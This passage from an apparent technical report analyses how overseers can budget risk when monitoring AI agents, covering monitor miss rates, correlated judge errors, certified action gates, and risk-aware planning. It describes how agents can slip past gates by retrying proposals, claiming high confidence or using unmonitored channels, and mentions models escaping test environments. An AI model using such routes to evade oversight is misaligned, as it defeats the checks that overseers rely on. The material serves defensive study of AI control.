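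An overseer can avoid most of the overcounting by budgeting for the agent's first entry into the violating mode, which can happen only once. Suppose a compliant agent has a 0.1% chance of switching to that mode at each of the 20 steps and never switches back. Adding up the probabilities of being in the violating mode at each step gives 25%. Adding the starting belief that the agent is already in that mode to the 20 chances of switching gives 0.21% + 20 × 0.1% ≈ 2.2%, which is almost exactly the true risk.

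The lower figure is correct for a constraint that counts violating runs. An overseer concerned with the amount of damage needs a separate limit on damage.

### Repeated proposals

Many AI systems produce several candidate actions, or try again after a refusal. Consider a gate that tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one 5% of the time. If an agent submits k unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is

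1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

This is 40% for 10 proposals and 92% for 50. Wan and colleagues stress that the agent can defeat the gate without intending to, through variety and retrying. At the running monitor's 20% miss rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 67% of the time.

Dependence between the errors can lower or raise this probability. If the gate's errors always occur together, the probability stays at 5%. If no two errors ever occur together, it is k × 5%, which reaches 100% at 20 proposals.

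The overseer could cap the number of proposals and divide the permitted error among them. A total of 5% split across 50 proposals leaves 0.1% for each, so each test has to be much stricter and will refuse more safe actions. The overseer could also stop the run at the first refusal to prevent a second attempt. Without either measure, the 5% is a poor guide to the agent's chance of eventually succeeding. Retrying is common, as Fayyazi and colleagues found when they blocked violations.

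### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues propose that the gate certify its set of permitted actions at each step before it considers any proposal. The error to control is then a set that contains at least one unsafe action.

They prove that the probability of this error equals the worst-case probability that an agent carries out an unsafe proposal:

- If an agent carries out an unsafe proposal, the proposal was in the certified set, so the set contained an unsafe action.
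- Whenever the set contains an unsafe action, an agent that knew everything about the situation could choose it.

Retrying doesn't help the agent, because the set stays the same between attempts. The result holds for any agent, even one that knows the true state and the gate's errors. A developer could therefore replace the model without repeating the safety argument, and a worse model would only have more proposals refused.

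An action is "unsafe" here if the designers have no proof that it keeps the system within its rules and leaves the fallback available. Such an action may still be harmless, so a system can be safe even if the error is uncontrolled. But a guarantee about what the gate admits requires controlling the error.

The gate builds the set by keeping a region of possible states that should contain the true state throughout the run, and certifying only actions that are safe everywhere in that region. The region has to contain the true values of all hidden quantities at once. If 13 independent quantities each have a 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain their true values only 51% of the time. Widening each interval from ±1.96 to ±2.89 standard deviations raises this to 95%.

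The risk ledger of Wan and colleagues then bounds the probability of a violation during a run:

Pr(violation) ≤ Γ + Σₜ εₜ + η

- Γ is the estimation risk, the probability that the true state is ever outside the region.
- εₜ is the admission risk at step t, the probability that the gate certifies an action that is not safe throughout the region.
- η is the design-time risk, the probability that the safety argument itself fails, for instance because the fallback doesn't work as its designers expected.

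If the gate uses a fixed rule to check that an action is safe throughout the region, εₜ is zero. A 1% budget could then be split into 0.7% for estimation and 0.3% for the design. If the gate instead used a statistical test with a 0.1% error at each of 20 steps, admission alone could use 2%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping all the statistical risk in the estimate of the state. Poor observations then make the region larger and the certified set smaller, in line with their theorem on the trade-off between risk and usefulness.

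The ledger suits the running example poorly because its bound has to hold for every agent, so it cannot use a 1% prior that the agent is violating. An agent that always violated would go undetected by the monitor 20% of the time, so a gate that treated the absence of an alarm as proof of compliance would have an estimation risk of at least 20%. The method is better suited to facts about the agent's surroundings, such as which files contain customer data.

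### Ways around the gate

The ledger assumes that the agent can act only through the gate. If the agent can bypass the gate with probability p and always tries something unsafe, it will succeed with probability at least p, however good the certified set is.

A gate's own rules can also contain a bypass. Wan and colleagues see no harm in a gate that narrows its certified set to the actions an agent suggests, since this can only remove actions. But if the gate skips its checks whenever the agent reports high confidence, the agent can get any action through by always reporting high confidence.

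Real test environments have failed in this respect. Besides the misconfigured Anthropic exercises, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The people running such tests would probably have put p close to zero.

Even a measured p can be hard to interpret. AINews reports that less than 0.1% of the activity of OpenAI's internal agents is outside its monitoring system, mostly in custom or local deployments. If the gaps were spread at random over actions, about 2% of 20-action runs would contain an unmonitored action. If they are concentrated in a few deployments, only about 0.1% of runs are affected, but those runs are entirely unmonitored. An agent that looks for gaps could find them more often than either figure suggests. OpenAI was also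 still only planning to block high-risk actions before they happen, so the system was not yet a gate.

Finally, the ledger covers a single gate. If several gates control different channels, the information one gate needs may depend on decisions at another, and Wan and colleagues say the calculation would have to be redone.

### A second monitor

An overseer may use several monitors so that one catches what another misses. In the running example, two silent monitors with independent errors lower the belief in a violation from 1% to 0.045%, which is below even the equal share of 0.05%. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, the belief stays at 0.21%, the same as with one monitor.

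Suppose the overseer stops a run when either of two monitors flags it. If the overseer knows only that each monitor misses 20% of violating runs, the share that both miss could be anything from 0% to 20%, so it can't guarantee a lower miss rate than with one monitor. If each monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, the union bound limits the combined rate to 5% + 5% = 10%. Unless the overseer has evidence about how the monitors' errors are related, adding the second monitor therefore raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms without lowering the limit on misses.

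The same problem affects other combinations of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes and points out that layers of protection add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions.

Correlation offers a way to describe the cases in between. If both monitors have miss rate m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, they both miss a violating run with probability

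m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

For m = 20%, this is 4% when ρ = 0 and 20% when ρ = 1.

### How alike language models' errors are

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

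A monitor can share errors with the agent it watches as well as with other monitors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of effective votes is

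k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

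*SynthAVE* (2026) reports similar figures for labelling products in online shops, where 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, which was no better than its best member, this panel outperformed every individual judge.

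Newer models are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) finds that monitors also become more alike as they become more competent, so combining them helps less.

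Mixing strong and weak models makes the judges' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier judges from different companies did better on their own, with 93.3%. The number of effective votes measures how much evidence a panel adds and does not predict how often its majority is right.

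Majority voting may also be the wrong rule for an overseer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. An overseer that stops a run when any monitor flags it can catch a problem that only one monitor detects, but it will also raise more false alarms.

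The table applies the measured correlations to two silent monitors in the running example, assuming that each correlation is the same in violating and compliant runs.

| Correlation between errors | Both miss a violating run | Belief after two silences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% | 0.045% |
| 0.21 (open-weight judges, Hossain and colleagues) | 7.4% | 0.081% |
| 0.39 (nine judges, Kohli) | 10.2% | 0.11% |
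| 0.56 (three frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues) | 13.0% | 0.14% |
| 1 (a copy) | 20.0% | 0.21% |

At every measured correlation, the belief exceeds the equal share of 0.05%, which two independent monitors would have met. But the correlations come from judging text and may differ for monitors that watch agents. It is safer for the overseer's staff to measure the joint miss rate directly, by testing both monitors on runs they know to be violating and counting how many both miss. If they find no joint misses in 74 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%.

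### A budget for interventions

False alarms also add up when a monitor checks after every step. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets one false-alarm budget for the whole run. The monitor is meant to stop coding agents that are going to fail at their task, so a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded.

They first learn a set of simple rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool returned an error". At each step t, Xₜ is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise. One match proves little, so the method accumulates evidence. The evidence E starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

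exp(λXₜ) ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ))

Here p₀ is a high rate of matches for a successful run, and λ controls how strongly each step counts. The overseer intervenes when E reaches 1/α.

The formula works like a series of fair bets. If the rules match with probability p₀, the factor averages 1, so E does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the overseer looks. In the paper's experiment, the overseer could intervene at any of 451 steps. The union bound would have split α = 1% into shares of about 0.002% per step, whereas the betting method does not need to split it.

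Some successful runs will match the rules more often than p₀ allows. If their share is at most ε₀, the probability of a false intervention is at most α + ε₀. If ε₀ is 2%, this limit is 3% when α is 1% and 7% when α is 5%. A larger α also makes it easier to catch failing runs.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, using the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on another 120. The method stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, and saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). With their chosen settings, each matching step raised the evidence by about 6.5%, so the method could intervene only after at least 73 matching steps. That may be acceptable for saving computation, but it is too slow for an agent that can do serious harm in one step.

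The false-alarm rate in the test was 13.6%, slightly above the 11% that α = 1% and ε₀ = 10% would suggest. With only 22 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 35%, so the test neither confirms nor refutes the budget. The paper's full theorem also allows for errors in learning the rules from a limited number of runs. The learning data contained 34 successful runs, and for that sample size the simplified version of the bound is about 37% at 95% confidence, even if the learned rules are perfectly stable.

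## Choosing when to act, look again or stop

A risk budget limits how much risk each decision may carry, but the overseer can also lower that risk by gathering evidence before it decides. At any point in a run, it can let the agent's next action through, take another reading or stop. In belief-space planning, the overseer compares these options by how they affect both the state and its belief about the state, so an option that only provides information can be the best one.

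### When a reading is worth taking

Suppose the overseer in the running example may release a run only if its belief in a violation is at most 0.05%. Without a reading, the belief is 1%, so the overseer has to stop every run. With one reading, the belief is 0.21% at best, so it still has to stop every run. Two independent silent readings lower the belief to 0.045%, and the overseer can proceed. The probability of two silences is

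0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.9025 ≈ 89.4%

In this example, a released run is worth 1, a stopped run is worth 0 and each reading subtracts c. A planner that looks only one step ahead would never take the first reading, because neither result would change its decision to stop, and reading once before stopping is worth −c. A longer plan is to stop after a flag, read again after a silence, and release the run after two silences. The overseer takes the second reading in 94.25% of runs, so this plan is worth 0.894 − 1.9425c. That is better than stopping at once as long as c is less than 46% of the value of a released run.

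Looking further ahead helps again. One flag and four readings without one lead to a belief of 0.032%, so an overseer that can take up to five readings doesn't have to stop after one flag. The table shows the results for 10,000 runs.

| Plan | Compliant runs released, of 9,900 | Violating runs released, of 100 | Average readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one reading | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Release after two silences, stop at the first flag | 8,935 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
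| Release after two silences, or after four silences and one flag | 9,741 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

The longer plan stops 159 compliant runs instead of 965 and takes slightly more readings on average. These results depend on the errors in the readings being independent. If every later reading only repeated the first, the overseer would have to stop every run.

### The risk of a whole plan

Real problems have far too many plans to work through by hand. The standard formal version of the planning problem is the chance-constrained POMDP, which Chatterjee and colleagues define as a POMDP with a number of steps, a set of unsafe states and a risk limit Δ. A policy is a rule that selects an action after every possible history. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most Δ.

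Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived this probability, the execution risk, for systems with hidden states. Let r(b) be the probability that the present state is unsafe under belief b, and let a be the action that the policy selects. The execution risk is then

er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ Pr(o | b, a, safe so far) × er(bₒ)

At the last step, er(b) equals r(b). The planner computes the next belief bₒ by removing the unsafe states from b, rescaling the probabilities of the remaining states to sum to 1, and then applying the usual update for action a and observation o.

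The planner removes the unsafe states because r(b) has already counted them, and the second term should add only failures that first occur later. Removing them gives the 2.2% found earlier for a silence followed by 20 steps, each with a 0.1% chance that a compliant agent switches to the violating mode. If the planner carried the ordinary belief forward instead, it would count the same violating runs again at every step and get 22.5%.

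This problem doesn't arise when a planner can see the state. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) studies that case and defines execution risk only for histories in which every state so far was safe. An overseer of an AI system can't tell whether the system's history is one of these, so it needs two beliefs. It uses a belief conditioned on past safety to add up risk, and the ordinary belief to judge what the agent is doing now. If it used the conditioned belief for both, it would assume at every step that nothing had gone wrong yet.

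When the overseer chooses between releasing, reading and stopping, the unsafe state is "violating and released". Taking a reading cannot lead to this state, so r(b) is zero until the overseer releases the run. The two-reading plan has an execution risk of 89.4% × 0.045% ≈ 0.04%, which is the joint probability from the earlier discussion of guarantees.

### Searching for the best plan

The algorithm of Santana and colleagues, called RAO*, searches forward through the beliefs that the planner could come to hold:

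1. Start from the initial belief and work out which beliefs each action and observation would lead to.
2. Give every unexplored belief two optimistic estimates: a reward at least as high as any policy could earn from there, and an execution risk no higher than the lowest one achievable.
3. Work back to the start. Discard every action whose risk is over the limit even on the optimistic estimates, and select the best policy that remains.
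4. Explore a belief that this policy could reach, and repeat. When the policy has no unexplored beliefs left, it is the best deterministic policy, meaning the best one that makes no random choices.

RAO* saves work by using the risk estimates to rule out branches early. If execution risk is limited to 0.05%, it can reject releasing a run after one silence without examining the rest of the plan. That action alone would add 94.25% × 0.21% ≈ 0.2% to the plan's risk, and no other branch can have a negative risk to offset it.

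Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* on two problems, restoring a power supply and planning for autonomous science agents. Its speed depends on good estimates, which are hard to get in an unfamiliar environment. Ayton and Williams point out that, in the worst case, RAO* has to recompute the best policy each time it adds new states and may go through every possible policy.

Optimistic risk estimates are a problem if the search has to stop early. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a risk limit of two-thirds. The search has not yet reached one of the states, so it assigns that state a risk of zero. The best policy so far then seems to have a risk of one quarter, but its true risk is three quarters, above the limit. Their algorithm instead keeps an upper bound on the risk, which starts at 1 and falls only as simulations find enough histories that end well.

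An overseer can also complete an unfinished plan by stopping the run whenever it reaches an unexplored belief. The plan's risk is then fully known, provided that stopping is safe, which it may not be if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

RAO* also considers only deterministic policies, which can do much worse than policies with random choices. Suppose the overseer can take only one reading and has a 0.05% limit on execution risk. Releasing every silent run would have a risk of 0.2%, so the best deterministic policy stops every run. A policy that released a random quarter of the silent runs would stay within the limit and let 23.6% of all runs continue. Ayton and Williams still prefer deterministic policies for planning missions, because people can interpret and repeat them more easily.

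Their own algorithm, Vulcan, replaces the limit on the whole plan's risk with a stricter condition that it can check on each history separately. The original limit links all the plan's branches, because a risky action in one leaves less risk for the others. Vulcan's plans averaged a few percent less reward than the best possible ones, but it ran more than ten times faster than heuristic search on large problems. It found a plan for a problem with about 3.5 × 10¹³ states in three minutes, though those states were all visible. If the search stops early, Vulcan has checked the less likely histories only part of the way.

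### Plans that knowingly break their limit

A plan can meet its limit on expected cost exactly and still lead to behavior that no overseer would want. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks incurs a cost of 10 for wheel damage. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover has a sensor that identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

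The expected cost of driving through tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks there and 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which meets the limit. The best plan under this limit therefore takes tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although tunnel B has zero cost. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

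The same thing can happen with a limit on the probability of failure, because that probability is the expected value of a cost that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the running example, an overseer with a 1% limit on execution risk could release every run, including the flagged ones. Each flagged run would have a 13.9% probability of a violation, but the unflagged runs would bring the average down to 1%. If a released run counts as a benefit, the best plan under this limit is to ignore the monitor.

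Such a plan also fails if the planner reconsiders it along the way. In a simplified version of the example, always taking tunnel A has an expected reward of 12, and choosing tunnel B at the start gives 10. A rover that sets out for tunnel A, sees rocks and replans under the same limit of 5 will switch to tunnel B. On average, it then gets less than the 10 it could have had by choosing tunnel B at the start.

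Ho and colleagues respond by applying the limit after every possible history. The cost that the planner expected to incur up to that point, plus the cost it expects from then on, must stay within the original limit. Without discounting, the remaining allowance d is easy to update:

d(next history) = d(history) − expected cost of the action just taken

After a report of rocks, the rover still has an allowance of 5, so it may not take tunnel A, which has an expected cost of 8. After a report of no rocks, the expected cost is 2, so it may take the tunnel. The rover can still hit rocks, but only if its sensor was wrong. Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy satisfies these constraints, at least one of the best such policies is deterministic. In their tests, the new policies earned rewards comparable to those of the old ones without the self-destructive behaviour.

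When an overseer makes a single release decision, a recursive limit is the threshold rule on the belief. Over a longer run, the limit also subtracts the risk already taken. An overseer with a 1% risk budget that has let through steps with a total expected risk of 0.4% has 0.6% left, whatever its latest reading. But the limit subtracts each step's risk as the planner estimated it at the time, so the remaining budget doesn't shrink if a log later shows that an early step probably did harm. An overseer should therefore also update its estimate of past harm.

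*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires the expected future cost to be below a threshold set for the current state, after every history that can occur. Past costs don't count towards this limit, so low costs in early steps cannot offset high costs later.

This is another reason for a policy to take past steps into account. Suppose an agent works on either a confidential file, where the threshold is 0, or a public one, where it is 1. Both tasks end in the same step, where the agent can send an email with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1. If the policy depends only on the current step, the agent can never send the email, because doing so would exceed the threshold for the confidential task. If the policy also depends on which task came before, the agent can send the email when the file is public.

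Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best policy that uses no memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. The problem becomes tractable if the policy can use memory. Their algorithm computes, for each state, the combinations of reward and cost that some permitted policy can achieve. During the run, it stores only the next target combination, a pair of numbers, instead of the whole history. The method assumes that the planner sees the state. An overseer who cannot see it would have to apply the method to beliefs about the state, of which there are infinitely many.

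### Staying safe while looking

Gathering evidence can itself be dangerous, because an overseer might learn most about an agent by giving it real access and watching what it does. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, deal with the same conflict between learning and safety in robots that don't know exactly where they are. In their design, one controller steers towards the goal, another steers towards places where the robot can learn its position, and a safety filter corrects the resulting command when necessary.

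The filter represents the belief by thousands of possible positions, called particles. Several times between measurements, it looks for the smallest change to the command that keeps a required share of the particles out of the unsafe area. Conformal prediction turns that share into a guarantee that the robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. Over a mission with M such intervals, the guarantee is

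Pr(safe throughout the mission) ≥ (1 − δ)ᴹ

To keep the total risk over M intervals below Δ, the designer must set the risk allowed in each interval to δ = 1 − (1 − Δ)^(1/M). The paper prints 1 − Δ^(1/M), which would make Δ the guaranteed probability of safety instead of the permitted risk. With 50 measurements and a total risk of 1%, δ is about 0.02%, which requires almost 5,000 particles in the filter. Two of the simulated tasks used δ = 1%, which guarantees only a 60.5% probability of safety over 50 intervals.

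In practice the robots did much better than that. The table shows 100 simulated runs in which a robot navigated using noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna.

| Controllers in use | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal and safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal and information | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| All three | 95% | 98% | 95% |

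The filter alone kept the robot safe but usually left it stuck, because the robot never learned its position well enough to pass the unsafe area. Information-gathering alone got it to the goal, but often through the unsafe area. Even with all three controllers, the robot can get stuck when the filter blocks the movement that would provide information. Vahs and colleagues have the system check whether the uncertainty has stopped falling and, if so, switch to the most informative safe direction. They also tested the system on a floating robot that located itself by bumping into walls.

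The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, that the filter can always find a suitable command, and that a new measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues did not see the last assumption fail in their experiments, but in oversight it fails whenever a monitor raises a flag. The running monitor's flag moves the belief from 1% to 13.9% in one step, so an overseer could not use the mission guarantee without accounting for such jumps.

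Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a harder case in which the hidden state is another agent's intention. A self-driving car meets a person at the roadside who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine places. The car updates the probability of each hypothesis as the person moves. Its safety filter ignores hypotheses whose probability has fallen below a threshold, so it has fewer possible movements to guard against.

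This made the car safer and more useful. In 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents, the car stayed safe in 94.3% of trials and finished its task in 99.8%, compared with 77.7% and 37.6% with a filter that did not use beliefs. But the opponent also learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform, so the car identified the opponent's intentions too late.

To certify the filter, Hu simulated 20,000 encounters from random starting points and counted 438 failures. That supports a claim that the filter is at least 97.34% safe, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the test was misleading. Most failures came from wrong beliefs. The car misjudged what the person might do in 475 encounters and failed in 338 of them. It failed in 100 of the other 19,525.

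Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict, at the start of an encounter, whether the car's inference would be reliable, and certified the filter only for encounters that pass this check. With 107 failures in another 20,000 simulations, the certified safety rose to 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of encounters. In those cases, the car has to hand control to a human driver or use a more cautious filter.

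An overseer could do the same by certifying a monitor only for the kinds of task where staff have shown that it works, and sending the rest to a person. However, Hu's guarantee covers only encounters with one fixed opponent, so the overseer would have to repeat the certification if an AI agent changed its behaviour after further training or in response to the filter.

### Paying for observations

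Sometimes the overseer can find out the truth, but not at every step, for instance because a person has to investigate. In *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026) consider a controller in a data centre that can query a distant robot's exact state, but each query uses resources. At each step, the controller selects the action that looks best under its current belief. If that action would fall short of the best one by more than a set tolerance, the step counts as an outage. The aim is to query the state before at least a share 1 − α of all outages, in time to correct the action.

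The method compares the outage probability under the current belief with a threshold μ:

1. If the probability is at least μ, query the state. Otherwise, query it anyway with a small probability ρ.
2. If the query reveals an outage that the threshold would have missed, lower μ by η(1 − ρ − α) ÷ ρ, where η sets the speed of learning.
3. If it reveals an outage that the threshold caught, raise μ by ηα.
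4. In all other cases, leave μ unchanged.

A short calculation shows why this works. Let m be the share of outages for which the estimated probability is below μ. Random queries find a share ρ of these, so the controller misses a share m(1 − ρ) of all outages. Averaged over all outages, those below the threshold lower μ by ηm(1 − ρ − α), and those the threshold catches raise it by η(1 − m)α. The two changes balance when m(1 − ρ) = α, which means the controller misses a share α of outages.

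The guarantee holds for every sequence of states and every way of forming beliefs, so the beliefs don't need to be calibrated. Its error term shrinks as outages accumulate. In simulations with a target of 30%, the method met the target with accurate, overconfident and underconfident beliefs. An overconfident controller had to query more often, but it didn't miss a higher share of outages.

The error term is too large for rare and serious failures. If ρ is 10% and the overseer wants 95% confidence, the main part of the term is 81 percentage points after 100 outages and still about 8 after 10,000. The guarantee also covers only the long-run share of missed outages, not the risk at the next step. Talli and colleagues assume that a query reveals the true state, but asking a language model gives only another uncertain observation. The method would suit an overseer that handles many small errors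 and can have a reliable person check any of them.

### An action that is safe in every remaining state

In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) apply these ideas to language-model agents. A harness is the software between a model and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as updating a record, and the harness decides whether to carry out, change, delay or refuse it. The tool's response is still uncertain when the harness decides.

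Let y be what the harness observes and a the model's proposal. For each state x that is possible given y and a, let S(x, a) be the set of responses that the harness can carry out in x and that keep the system safe whatever happens next. A harness that decides from y and a can keep the system safe if and only if, for every pair of y and a that can occur, the sets S(x, a) for all possible states x have at least one response in common. This condition is necessary because the harness must respond in the same way to states it cannot tell apart, so its response must be safe in all of them. It is sufficient because the harness can choose a shared response every time.

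Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough. Suppose only responses 1 and 2 are safe in one state, only 2 and 3 in another, and only 1 and 3 in a third. Any two of these states share a safe response, but no response is safe in all three.

The model's proposal is also evidence about the hidden state. If the model would propose one action only in some states and another only in the rest, the harness can use the proposal to rule out states, and there may again be one response that is safe in all the states that remain. This requires a reliable list of what the model might propose in each state. If the model makes the same proposals whether or not it is violating, they don't help the harness detect a violation.

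The model's proposals also depend on the history of the run, and Zhong and Zhu show that simplifying this history can remove a safety guarantee. Designers might replace the history with a list of everything the model could propose in each state. This list is complete, but it includes combinations of state and proposal that would never occur in a safe run, and the harness has to guard against those too. In a small example with two states and two histories, the version with the full history has a safe starting point in each state, while the simplified version has none. The same problem applies to agents that summarise their own history to save space. A summary can replace the history only if it keeps every distinction that affects which responses are safe.

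Zhong and Zhu tested the theory with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-4 families on 30 tasks, each requiring two, four or six updates to a record. Two servers could receive an update, but only one was valid at any time. Sending an update to the wrong server or saving the same update twice counted as a violation. A server could also confirm an update without saving it. The harness could send the update to server A or B, or hold it. In 428 of 450 runs, the model made only proposals that the theory covers. The table shows the results of those runs with the full harness and with one part removed at a time.

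| Harness | Violations | Tasks completed | Completion verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| No telemetry (cannot see which server is valid) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can send updates only to server A | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Cannot check whether an update was saved | 0 | 410 | not possible |

Sending an update to A or B is safe only if that destination is valid, and without telemetry the harness can't tell which one is. Holding is the only response that is safe in both cases, so the harness held every task at the first update. There were still no violations, but completed tasks fell from 428 to 0. When the experimenters required the harness to send every update instead of holding, it broke the rule in half of a balanced set of cases.

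The zeros follow from the design. Zhong and Zhu programmed the harness to hold when it could not identify the valid server or could not send to it. When it could not check whether an update was saved, it sent each update once and moved on. The results illustrate the theorem but do not estimate how often real systems would fail. The 410 completed tasks in the last row are harder to explain. With the full harness, about 5% of first attempts were not saved and had to be sent again. If these failures were independent, one would expect only about 350 completed tasks without second attempts.

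The last row also shows why an overseer may need to look again after an action as well as before it. With the full harness, a check after each update showed whether retrying was safe. Without the check, the harness could not safely retry or determine which tasks it had finished.

Requiring safety in every remaining state ignores how probable each state is. Under this rule, the overseer in the running example could never release a run, because silence doesn't rule out the violating mode. Zhong and Zhu allow for a small risk by adding up the probability, over all steps, that one of their assumptions fails. They require each of these probabilities to be justified by more than a frequency observed in one experiment, and they point out that a failure nobody thought to include in the model has no known probability.

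## When the overseer's belief is wrong

An overseer's belief can be wrong because the overseer starts from a wrong prior, uses a wrong observation model, or uses a model of the system that omits a failure nobody thought of. These errors carry over into every guarantee computed from the belief.

### Wrong numbers

The overseer in the running example assumes a prior of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, which give a belief of 0.21% after silence. The table shows what the belief should be if one or both of these numbers are wrong.

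| True prior | True miss rate | Correct belief after silence | Runs flagged | Violating runs released, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.21% | 5.75% | 20 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.3% | 12.5% | 200 |
| 1% | 60% | 0.63% | 5.35% | 60 |
| 10% | 60% | 6.6% | 8.5% | 600 |

The bottom row, for example, comes from (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.060 ÷ 0.915. Raising the prior to 10% multiplies the odds of a violation by 11, and raising the miss rate to 60% multiplies them by 3, so the two errors together multiply them by 33. An overseer with a threshold of 0.5% would still compute a 0.21% chance of a violation in all four cases, so it would release silent runs in each of them, but it would be right to do so only in the top row.

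The overseer has a good chance of noticing the wrong prior, because the monitor would flag 12.5% of runs instead of the expected 5.75%, and a few hundred runs would make the difference obvious. A higher miss rate lowers the share of flagged runs, which looks like a drop in violations. If the overseer used the new flag rate to correct its prior, it would conclude that only 0.47% of runs were violating. The probability it assigns to a violation in an unflagged run would then fall to 0.10%, when it should have risen to 0.63%.

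Further readings also help when the prior is wrong, but not when the miss rate is. If the monitor's errors are independent, each silence divides the odds of a violation by 4.75, so two more silences more than make up for the wrong prior. With the wrong miss rate, the overseer treats every silence as stronger evidence of safety than it is, and the error compounds. After five silences it would put the probability of a violation at about 0.0004%, when the correct figure is about 240 times higher, at 0.10%.

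### A state that nobody listed

If the overseer's model leaves out a state, the overseer assigns it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps that probability at zero whatever the overseer observes.

In the Anthropic cybersecurity exercises, staff did not realise that the test was connected to the open internet. When Anthropic investigated, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. This search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. Staff found this set only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

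Suppose that 0.5% of runs in the example are in an unsafe third mode that the monitor cannot distinguish from compliance. After two silences, the two-mode model gives a belief of 0.045% that the run is unsafe. The true probability is 0.55%, and further silences would never bring it below 0.5%.

An overseer can reserve some probability for a mode it hasn't listed, but it has no observation model for that mode. The cautious assumption is that no reading can distinguish the mode from compliance. Under that assumption, an overseer that reserves 0.5% could never meet a limit of 0.05% by monitoring. It would have to restrict what the agent can do, which limits the harm from an unlisted mode but doesn't make the mode less probable.

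### Guarding against every nearby model

One remedy for wrong numbers is to require the chance constraint to hold for every probability distribution in a set around the estimated one. Operations researchers call this a distributionally robust chance constraint:

Pr_Q(violation) ≤ α for every distribution Q in the set

If the set contains every distribution within a total-variation distance ρ of the estimate, the worst of them raises the probability of a violation by ρ. The constraint therefore becomes

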